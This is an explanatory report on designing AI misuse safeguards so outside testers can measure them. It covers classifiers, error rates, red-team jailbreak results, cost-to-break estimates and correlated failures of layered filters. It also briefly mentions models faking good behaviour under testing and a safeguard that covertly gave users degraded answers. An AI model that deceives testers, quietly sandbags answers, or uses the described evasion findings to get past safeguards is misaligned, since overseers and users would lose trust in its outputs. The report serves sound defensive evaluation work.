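# Designing AI safeguards so that independent parties can measure them

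## What safeguards are and who measures them

AI safeguards are technical and procedural measures meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. Developers of large language models build them because a model that can help a student revise virology can also help someone build a weapon. Most of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, and people reach them through a chat page or an API, the interface that other software uses. Each request passes through checks that the developer controls and the user mostly cannot see. Developers publish claims about how well these checks work, but whether anyone else can test those claims depends a good deal on how the developer built the safeguards and what it disclosed.

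### One request and the layers it meets

Suppose a user asks a hosted model how to make a virus spread more easily between people. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a useful example because Anthropic has explained its biology safeguards at some length. OpenAI's documents fill in the parts Anthropic covers more briefly.

Developers can start adding safeguards long before a model receives any requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes in its report on mitigations how developers can filter weapons-related text out of the training data and then train the model to refuse harmful requests, using examples of good refusals and rewards for preferred answers. The Forum acknowledges that refusal training changes the model's surface behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge, so a model that refuses a blunt request may still answer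 a disguised one.

The virus question first goes through a classifier, a smaller AI system that scores text for signs of a restricted subject. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that if the score is high enough, the system bypasses Fable 5 and sends the question to Opus 5, a capable model that knows less biology and so is less useful to a malicious user. The user sees a notice of this fallback. If the score is low, the question goes to Fable 5, which may still refuse because of its training. Some developers also run a classifier on the finished answer, which can catch a harmful reply to a question that looked harmless.

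The last layer acts on accounts and takes longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the company released the model GPT-6 Astra, lists "offline detection and threat disruption" alongside trained refusals and classifiers. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI may block an identifier after suspicious biological or chemical activity, and the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. OpenAI investigates further when a case points to serious real-world harm, and its *Our commitment to community safety* adds that the company notifies law enforcement when a threat to others looks imminent and credible.

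An account's history can also affect how safeguards treat its requests. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it rates as higher risk, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions work on "account trust signals". Two testers who send the same prompt from different accounts may therefore be testing different safeguards without knowing it.

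If the virus question fails, any of several layers may have stopped it, so the result alone doesn't show which one did. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing layers separately, which locates the weak component, and also together, which is closer to real use and can expose failures that appear only in combination. Readers can easily mistake a figure for one layer for a figure for the whole system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, reports how often Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards). OpenAI ran those tests without its production classifiers and warns that the results cover "only one layer".

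The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, offers a tidier way to sort the layers, as part of a five-step procedure for evaluating them. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes three classes:

- **System safeguards** prevent people who already have access from drawing harmful behaviour out of the system. Refusal training, classifiers and fallbacks belong here.
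- **Access safeguards** keep dangerous people from reaching the system at all, for example through identity checks and bans.
- **Maintenance safeguards** keep the system and access safeguards effective over time. OpenAI's round-the-clock programme for investigating newly found jailbreaks is one.

The institute leaves out protection against theft of the model itself. The classes of safeguard differ in how testers can measure them. Anyone with an account and a good set of prompts can begin to measure a system safeguard. Testing an access safeguard means trying to gain access under false pretences, and testers can judge the quality of a maintenance safeguard only over months.

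### The testers and what they can see

Governments run some of the testing bodies. UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with developers (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, their Google-supported paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, also covers private organisations. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well models carry out substantial tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals of their own. AVERI works on auditing, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. Academics test public products or join the access programmes that some developers run for researchers. Embedded evaluators, who have continuing access inside a company, are a recent addition.

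Bug hunters work for a bounty, a payment for each flaw they report. SC World's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes a launch where different kinds of testers got different results, so the bounty result alone would have given too much confidence in the safeguards. A private bounty for Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions and no jailbreak. The firm 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to get ransomware from an older Claude model fitted with Fable's safeguards, and failed. Trajectory Labs, with a similar set-up and five days, got the model to exploit a browser flaw, though Anthropic notes that it tested an earlier version of the safeguards. UK AISI developed a jailbreak against the final launch version.

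Calling these testers "external" does not make clear how independent they are. A firm that hopes for another contract has some reason to keep the developer happy, whereas a bug hunter earns money only by finding a failure. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on third-party assessments distinguishes three jobs that outsiders may do: checking the developer's own tests, attacking the safeguards with methods they choose themselves, and providing expertise the developer lacks. Providing expertise may greatly improve a safeguard, but it does not give the public a separate measurement. The Forum adds that few organisations are yet equipped to carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

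Access also affects what a tester can find. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole system, including the means to retrain it. The paper is about dangerous capabilities, but the levels also apply to safeguards. In the virus example, a black-box tester sees whether the system answered the question, a grey-box tester might also see the classifier's score, and a white-box tester could examine the classifier itself.

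Researchers do not fully agree on the boundaries between access levels. Charnock and colleagues count the ability to fine-tune a model (to train it further on chosen examples) as white-box access, while Hurel and colleagues, who otherwise adopt the same scheme, count it as grey-box. The levels also don't cover how much information and time a tester gets, which Charnock and colleagues treat separately. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A tester with only black-box access can still work out what each layer of safeguards contributes if the developer supplies a version with the classifiers switched off, or one that does not refuse.

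Safeguards can interfere with testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Some of them withheld their private test questions altogether because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts for 30 days.

### Two error rates

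Two rates measure how often a safeguard fails. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get past it, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. For a classifier, both rates depend on the score threshold the developer sets, called the operating point. The invented counts below are for one classifier at two thresholds, tested with 200 attack attempts and 1,000 harmless biology questions.

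| Threshold | Attacks that got through | Attack success rate | Harmless requests blocked | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 of 200 | 4 ÷ 200 = 2% | 80 of 1,000 | 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8% |
| Lenient | 30 of 200 | 30 ÷ 200 = 15% | 10 of 1,000 | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1% |

The classifier is equally good in both rows. A developer could truthfully advertise a 2% attack success rate or a 1% false refusal rate, but not both at the same threshold. Either figure is therefore of little use unless the developer also reports the threshold and the other rate at that threshold.

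*Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes the launch safeguards as "deliberately conservative", and Anthropic acknowledges that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026 it announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Calculating a false refusal rate would also require the number of harmless requests and how many of those fell back. The drop alone doesn't show whether Anthropic moved the classifier's threshold, which trades one kind of error for the other, or improved the classifier, which can reduce both. Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, so at least part of the drop probably came from the classifier getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

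An attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In some of its tests of Astra, OpenAI gives the attacker *n* attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker with 50 attempts would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent (a skilled attacker learns from each failure, and a poor method may fail every time), so the calculation only illustrates how quickly a small rate can grow. This growth helps explain UK AISI's finding, reported by Computer Weekly, that every system it had tested could be bypassed in some way, although the level of protection varied widely. Evaluating a safeguard therefore means measuring how often it fails, against whom and after how much effort.

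### Working, described, measurable

A safeguard is measurable if its developer has built and disclosed it in a way that lets an independent party estimate how often it fails or how much effort it takes to defeat. Measurability is separate from whether the safeguard works or has been described publicly, since a safeguard can work without the public knowing it exists, and a developer can describe in detail one that does not work.

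Three hypothetical companies each have a filter against the virus question. Company A's filter catches nearly every attempt, but outsiders can't count its failures because the company never mentions the filter and gives people whose requests it catches a vaguer answer without telling them. Company B has published a long account of its filter, but a software fault switched the filter off last month and the terms of use forbid testing, so the public has only the description. Company C still runs an old keyword filter that is close to useless and appears in none of its documents, but outsiders can measure it because it returns a distinctive error whenever it blocks something. A student sends 500 reworded requests, gets 400 answers and calculates an attack success rate of 80%.

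A developer can brief a tester in confidence, so measuring safeguards does not require a public description of them. UK AISI accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and that not every party needs all of them.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a safeguard that Fable 5 had in its first days against requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. The model would answer such requests with deliberately reduced effectiveness and without notifying the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Even so, a user who received a poor answer could not tell an intervention from an ordinary mistake. Most outsiders had no unrestricted copy of the model for comparison, so they had little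 hope of estimating either error rate.

After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now fall back openly to another model, and refused API requests would return a reason. Testers need this kind of signal. Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, can record which model produced each reply when a Claude classifier triggers a fallback, so a tester who sends harmless requests can count the ones that Fable 5 did not answer. The attack success rate takes more work to measure because someone still has to judge whether the answers that came through were harmful.

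*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic reasoned that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas an invisible one can have a narrower target and be released quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic has since called its choice "the wrong tradeoff", but disclosure does carry a risk, because a notice that lets a tester count failures also lets an attacker see which attempts to abandon. Anyone who designs a safeguard for outside measurement therefore has to work out which choices of architecture and disclosure make the measurement possible, and how much robustness or secrecy each one sacrifices.

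## How a safeguard claim becomes a testable number

Many safeguard claims are too vague to test. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, once reported that it had "deployed filters" against abuse related to biological and chemical weapons. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post comparing the claims of four developers, criticizes xAI for not explaining what "filters" meant. A tester who got instructions for a nerve agent out of Grok would not have proved xAI wrong, because the company had claimed only that filters existed.

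Vague wording also causes problems outside the company. Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage catastrophic risks, and new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold the companies to account. Regulators who rely on them need claims specific enough to be proven false. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria to find out what each one commits the company to do.

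### What a testable claim contains

To make a claim testable, a developer has to specify the harm, the attacker, the attacker's resources, the system configuration, the time period and the pass mark. For example, a developer could replace "We have deployed filters against biological weapons abuse" with this invented testable version:

| Part of the claim | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Harm | Useful help with making a virus spread more easily between people, represented by a private set of 200 requests |
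| Attacker | One person with no training in biology and no inside knowledge of the safeguards |
| Resources | Up to $30,000, and 100 hours spent on getting past the safeguards |
| Configuration | Model version 2.1, through the API, on a standard account, with default settings and the launch classifiers switched on |
| Period | 1 March to 31 August |
| Pass mark | Useful answers to at most 5% of the 200 requests, and at most 2% of 1,000 harmless biology questions blocked |

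If a tester recruits suitable novices in June and one of them gets useful answers to 11 of the 200 requests within 100 hours, the claim is false.

A safeguard claim needs to describe the harm narrowly because developers protect some subjects far better than others, and a single figure for "misuse" would hide the difference. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of a UK AISI team that attacks safeguards, Davies reported that the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects.

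The attacker's skill and resources also matter, because a filter that stops a student may not delay a virologist for long. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) limits its argument to novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, defines a configuration to include the model, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the settings, the tools, the surrounding software and the safeguards (NTI, 2026). Companies may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers, so GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends a separate report for each major deployment.

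The pass mark needs a limit for each of the two error rates. The BioTIER benchmark, described in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, tests both whether models refuse dangerous requests and whether they answer safe ones.

### The UK institute's five steps

UK AISI's procedure for evaluating safeguards starts with the developer stating its requirements, which it can often derive from existing policies. The institute's example is the policy "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks". This is a rule for users, so a safeguard can't fail it. The institute turns it into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from being able to carry out such attacks, and suggests adding which attackers and assumptions the developer has in mind. Read literally, the requirement fails if even one user succeeds. Davies's team has jailbroken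 every model it has tried, so the requirement needs a pass mark to separate good safeguards from poor ones.

The second step is a plan that lists and describes the safeguards the developer will use. The plan settles part of the configuration, and a tester can use it to see which layers to look for.

The developer then gathers evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. UK AISI accepts several kinds, including red-teaming (attacks by people trying to bypass the safeguards) of the whole system or of single components, tests on existing sets of prompts, and automated attacks that use AI. Tests on fixed prompts take few resources and are easy to repeat, but the prompts can't be adapted after a refusal, as a human attacker's can. Third parties have their largest role in this step. They can gather the evidence themselves, for example through a bounty platform, or assess the developer's evidence.

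The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was good enough at launch. In the fifth step, the developer combines the evidence and the plan into a justification and decides whether they are sufficient. UK AISI sees value in letting relevant third parties criticise this justification and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary. It also offers a template of concrete questions based on the five steps, so that different developers' evaluations take a similar form.

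The procedure leaves a lot of power with the developer, who writes the requirement, picks the evidence and makes the decision. An outsider can object but can't rule that the safeguard has failed. The five steps also don't specify how much evidence is enough, and GovAI finds no agreed way to judge whether a safeguard is effective. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses which measurements to use and what thresholds to set for a given level of risk, and offers the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues as its answer.

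### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer whose assistant, without safeguards, could give real help to someone trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the expected harm stays below a threshold T, which could be a number of deaths or a sum of money per year.

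The measurements come from a red team. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests, and each member of the team tries to get the assistant to fulfil as many as possible, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). The developer can then plot, for each member, requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards.

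Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer tests them separately. In the main test, attackers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time a real attacker would need to get another account. That time comes from a second red team, which tries to get around the identity checks.

The curves show how much delay the safeguards cause. To estimate whether the delay prevents harm, the developer uses an "uplift model", which calculates yearly risk as

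R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f(t)* describes how long novices keep trying, and *p(t)* is their chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the assistant's uplift. (The paper's formula for the world without the assistant contains the wrong success curve, apparently a misprint, but its definitions make the intended one clear.)

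Safeguards enter the model only as lost time. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day to an unprotected assistant, *r* requests take *r/Q* days. With safeguards they take *r/Q + E(r)* days, where *E(r)* is the evasion time estimated from the red team's curves. The novice's chance of success after *r* requests stays the same and simply arrives later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose, for illustration, that ten novices make an attempt each year, and that five give up after 20 days and five after 70. A hundred fulfilled requests give a novice a 10% chance of success, while fewer than 60 don't help. Without safeguards, each novice makes five requests a day, so a hundred requests take 20 days. Evading the safeguards adds half a day per request, which raises the total to 70 days.

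| Scenario | Chance of success after 20 days | Chance of success after 70 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 5 × 0 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10% | 30% | 5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.30 = 2.00 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 10% | 5 × 0 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.50 |

The safeguards cut the uplift from 1.95 extra successes per year to 0.45. If the developer tolerates at most 0.1, it can't release the assistant. But if each request took a full day to get through, even the patient novices would manage only 58 requests before giving up, and the uplift would disappear.

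The result in this example also depends heavily on numbers that no red team can measure. Experts have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage they would do. The estimated risk is proportional to *a* and *D*, so a tenfold error in either produces a tenfold error in the result. An independent tester could repeat the red-teaming to check *E(r)*, but would have no comparable way to check the number of would-be attackers. Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more useful than no model. This seems right as long as the developer reports the measured evasion times separately from the experts' estimates.

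The threshold must also be justified. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objected that the first version of Anthropic's safety framework put numbers on catastrophe without rigorous justification. Kasirzadeh also warned that a company could argue for a higher threshold to move its own system into a lower risk class.

Several other assumptions carry much of the argument:

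- **The red team is at least as good as the attackers.** The developer hires contractors for their skill and pays them a bonus for the risk they uncover. They hold no shares in the company, since a shareholder would profit from a failed attack.
- **The test matches deployment.** The imagined developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. A red-teamer with a working jailbreak could rush through every request before the next update, while a real novice would need the answers over weeks. The test therefore also triggers an update after every three fulfilled requests.
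- **The model behaves the same way when tested.** Clymer and colleagues argued that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. This was a judgement about the models of 2025, so a developer would have to make it again for each new one.
- **Lost time is all that matters.** The uplift model has novices making the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and gives them no benefit from extra requests beyond a fixed number per day.

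Clymer and colleagues concede that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, but they think a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. Too much caution can make the model keep producing false alarms, which burden companies for no benefit.

The developer also promises to keep testing after release and to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any request, suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The risk takes three months to pass the threshold because novices need time to make use of their new access, so a month is fast enough. A month would be too slow for a harm that needs only a few requests or a few days, and the paper does not resolve such cases.

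### What a run of clean trials can support

A failure rate would be much simpler to report than a set of curves and, if the trials were independent, it would come with a well-understood margin of error. Suppose each attack gets through with probability *p* and a tester makes *n* independent attempts, all of which fail. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%, since a safeguard with a higher failure rate would produce a clean run even less often. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

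p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians know this as the rule of three, and laboratories that test fingerprint and face recognition use bounds of the same kind.

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a safeguard's failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. A safeguard that fails exactly 1% of the time would survive 300 attempts with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore claim only that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

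The bound fails against attackers who adapt, because it applies only to attempts drawn in the same way as the tester's. A real attacker looks for the weakest point and learns from each refusal. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of 1,000 attacks drawn at random from the more than 100 million possible combinations of 67 known techniques. If none of the 1,000 works on a model, the rule of three still allows for a success rate of 0.3% in the whole pool, or 300,000 working attacks. An attacker who finds just one of these can reuse it, which raises the safeguard's failure rate against that attacker to nearly 100%.

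Based on the 2,000 unsuccessful submissions to Claude Fable 5's private bounty, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.15%, yet UK AISI broke the launch version. Both results can be correct because the bound would describe the average bounty submission, and UK AISI had no reason to attack like a typical bounty participant.

### Measuring the cost of a break

If a determined attacker will probably get through eventually, it makes more sense to measure how much effort that takes than whether it happens. Davies compared two models released six months apart by the working time needed to break each one. The team needed about 10 minutes for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one. Recording both only as "broken" would have hidden this improvement.

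Timm and colleagues measure the cost in dollars, and they count an attack as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemistry. Their imagined attacker tries each candidate attack on eight requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than half. Survivors go through a longer test of 103 requests, enough to distinguish a true success rate of 75% from one of 85% with conventional error limits. The expected cost is roughly

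price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, one candidate in ten survives the first test and one in fifty is universal. The attacker spends 8 attempts on each candidate's first test and 95 more on each survivor, an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate. Finding a universal one takes about 50 candidates, so the total cost is 0.10 × 17.5 × 50 = $87.50. The full formula also corrects for near-duplicates, because ten variations on one trick expose a model less than ten different tricks do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost varies more than a hundredfold among four leading models.

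When no candidate works, Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to calculate a lower limit, which comes to $14,200. The report states with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much if a universal jailbreak exists. That is too strong if it refers to attackers in general, because the limit applies to someone who searches the same pool in the same way. The team left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses because running them at scale would have cost too much, though it acknowledges that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

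The main weakness of any such measure is that it depends on the tester's skill. Davies called time to break "a pretty rough metric". The team that reported the 10-minute result was using a public attack it already knew about, and a tester who had never seen that attack might have reported hours. Timm and colleagues measured the effect of skill. One experienced red-teamer assembled 500 attacks by hand from the same techniques, and these included roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the 1,000 random ones, on the two current models where the team found any. The result also depends on the attacker's procedure, since skipping the eight-request screen made a break between five and eleven times as expensive with the same attacks on the same models. The models ranked in the same order under this and other changes to the settings, which supports Timm and colleagues' view that their figures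 are good for comparison but are not real prices for attackers without FAR.AI's tools.

Testers can also report how much computation an attack takes, which removes some of the human variation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the total calculations an attack uses and finds that success rates over a fixed number of queries don't reflect very large differences in computation. Within a single model, some categories of harm took about five times as much computation to reach as others. But someone still has to choose which attacks to run, and the attack that needs the least computation may be one the tester hasn't thought of.

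A low cost to break is easier to interpret than a high one. If a competent tester breaks a safeguard for $100, then $100 was enough, even if other testers would have needed more. A high figure may mean that the safeguard is strong or that the tester was weak, so a developer who reports one should also describe the testers, their tools, their budget and their access.

### Whether the score tracks real harm

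The calculations so far have assumed that testers can recognise a successful attack. Kasirzadeh says that any measurement should be valid, meaning that it reflects what it is supposed to measure, and reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results. Both requirements are hard to meet when measuring harmful answers.

Timm and colleagues had too many answers for people to read, so they used a language model as three automated graders. The graders scored whether each answer complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. To check the graders, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample, and their agreement was 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reviewers then did a blind recheck of the 84 answers where the graders and people disagreed, and changed 18 of the human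 labels.

The graders matched these corrected labels 89% of the time. They wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the real breaks. If such graders find no breaks in 300 trials, the upper bound on the break rate is therefore about 1.3% (1% ÷ 0.764) instead of 1%. The effect on the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak could be larger. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. In biology, where the graders missed a third of the breaks, even an attack that worked every time would score about 67%. The misses are probably not spread evenly, since a complete and explicit answer should be easier to recognise. Timm and colleagues judge that the errors do not change the comparison between models, but the errors could still make a breakable safeguard appear unbroken.

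Experts also disagree about which requests are harmful. Two specialists rated each of the 180 most technical requests, and their agreement was lower in chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with ordinary industrial and teaching uses. The team partly addressed this by checking that the models nearly always treated these requests as harmful, and by adding a second set of 180 requests with more obvious intent.

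A harder problem is determining whether a "successful" answer would help anyone do harm. Timm and colleagues assessed whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to check, but not whether it was correct. An attack that produces specific but wrong answers could therefore count as a break. Checking correctness would require specialists and, for some subjects, laboratory work that nobody should do for a software test.

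Testers may also avoid the most dangerous questions, because writing them down could spread dangerous information. Clymer and colleagues would allow a developer to use safer substitutes if it can justify them, for example by showing that it trained its safeguards to refuse the substitutes as thoroughly as the dangerous questions. But the answer to a substitute may already be on the internet, so a red-teamer could know it in advance and have an easier time than a real novice. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* raises a related doubt about tests of what models know. Most of the biology tests developers report are public benchmarks, on which models soon reach the top scores, and it is unclear what high scores imply about the risk of someone making a weapon.

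### Tuning to the test

One objection to pass marks is that developers will aim at them. If a company knows that its filter must block 95% of the items on a certain list, it can train the filter on that list and pass without making anything else safer. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The survey finds that both safety scores and ordinary benchmark scores can rise while the property they stand for remains uncertain.

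The usual response is to keep the test items private and use new attacks. Clymer and colleagues propose withholding the harmful requests from the team that builds the safeguards, and letting the developer learn from red-team attacks only through the same patching process that runs in deployment. Ulurmak and Kurban call for test sets that change over time. They also want testers to fix the number of attempts in advance and tie each result to an exact version of the model, so that neither side can keep trying until it gets the number it wants.

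Test prompts are difficult to keep private when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer receives every prompt and may keep it. Some organisations withheld their private questions from Fable 5 for this reason. Responsible testers also deliberately share some of their material. Timm and colleagues sent developers an unredacted version of their report before publication so that the companies could fix the weaknesses. Those attacks will be less informative next time, but a tester who replaces them cannot be sure whether a better score comes from a stronger safeguard or easier attacks. Running some of the old attacks alongside the new ones would help to separate the two, since a safeguard that blocks only the old ones has probably been fitted to them.

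## Design choices that help testers, and what they give attackers

A tester with a precise claim to check and a private set of prompts may still be unable to measure a safeguard if its design prevents outsiders from telling what blocked a request, or which version did so. Six design choices matter most: separable layers, switches that turn a layer off, fixed versions, logs of which layer acted, test accounts exempt from bans, and disclosure of internal details such as thresholds. Most of these also help attackers to some degree, because attackers and testers do much the same work up to the point of getting a dangerous answer.

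### Separable layers

Layers are separable if a tester can run each one alone and also run the whole system. Developers stack layers because several imperfect protections can keep a system safe when some of them fail, a principle called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists this among the core principles of its safety work. But a second layer helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses, and testers can't tell whether it does from the layers' separate scores.

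Suppose filters A and B each miss 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks get through both. If the same attacks fool both, 5% get through and filter B adds nothing. The general formula is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. For these two filters it simplifies to 0.25% + ρ × 4.75%. With 10,000 attacks, the results would be:

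| Correlation of misses | Only A misses | Only B misses | Both miss | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 475 | 475 | 25 | 0.25% |
| 0.43 | 271 | 271 | 229 | 2.3% |
| 1 (same attacks) | 0 | 0 | 500 | 5% |

Testing each filter alone finds 500 misses in every row of the table, so it doesn't show how often both filters fail together. Testing only the pair gives that joint rate but not the reason for it. A joint rate of 2.3% could come from two good filters with a shared weakness, as in the table, or from two independent filters that each miss 15%, and a tester needs both kinds of test to tell which.

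The 0.43 in the middle row comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested AI judges that read an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, and stop the dangerous ones. It is the median correlation between pairs of judges, under the stricter of two ways of counting misses. Two judges each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. A list of 174 fixed text patterns missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% when combined with one of these judges, about what independence predicts. Judges from different companies shared nearly as many misses as judges from the same one, so a developer probably gains more from mixing kinds of safeguard than from mixing suppliers.

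However, nobody in this experiment was trying to evade the gates, and Yang points out that an attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them. The pattern list also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set about cloud services, which it was not designed to cover. When Yang added patterns for cloud services, the list's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new patterns caught no actions that had been getting past any group of three judges. A developer could truthfully report that the layer had improved even though the system as a whole had not.

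Adaptive attackers make the arithmetic even less reliable. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) placed seven safeguards around a small open model and ran automated attacks against each one separately and against all seven together. One classifier provided nearly all the protection, so they also tested the other six without it. The separate tests predicted a success rate of 47% of harmful requests, but attacks succeeded on 57% against the six together. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so combining them helped, but less than half as much as predicted.

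The false refusal rate was more surprising. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one layer tested alone, but the full stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused by itself. Some layers change the request or the model's instructions, so later layers receive different input than they did when tested alone. The main target was a weakly protected model from 2023, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current commercial systems, but any stack whose layers alter the input could have the same problem.

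An attacker with access to separate layers can work on them one at a time. Alotaibi and Ahmed mention research in which attackers defeated a whole pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence. But the developer can give testers access to the layers through a private interface, much like the test harness that biometric laboratories use, while ordinary users see only the combined result. If that interface is secure, making the layers separable reduces robustness only slightly.

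### Switches for testers

In a hosted system, the simplest way to separate layers is to let testers turn them off. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the AI Security Institute asked developers for this ability and for a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has not learned to refuse.

Running the model with all safeguards off gives testers a baseline. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to the unprotected model and gets 800 useful answers. The model couldn't answer the other 200 even without safeguards, so they shouldn't count as requests the safeguards blocked. If the tester still gets 40 useful answers with a filter on, the filter's miss rate is 40 ÷ 800 = 5%. A tester without the baseline would divide by 1,000 and report 4%.

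The baseline can also reveal a safeguard that does nothing. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 800 attack prompts to every safeguard, two safeguards blocked none of them and passed on the unprotected model's answers. The misses of these two were therefore perfectly correlated, which looked like a severe shared weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including an unprotected run in every such comparison.

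Each added layer doubles the number of on/off combinations, so testing them all soon becomes impractical. Seven layers have 128 combinations, but a tester could instead run 16 configurations: the unprotected model, each layer alone, the full stack, and the stack with each layer removed in turn. This would miss some interactions but show what each layer adds to the others.

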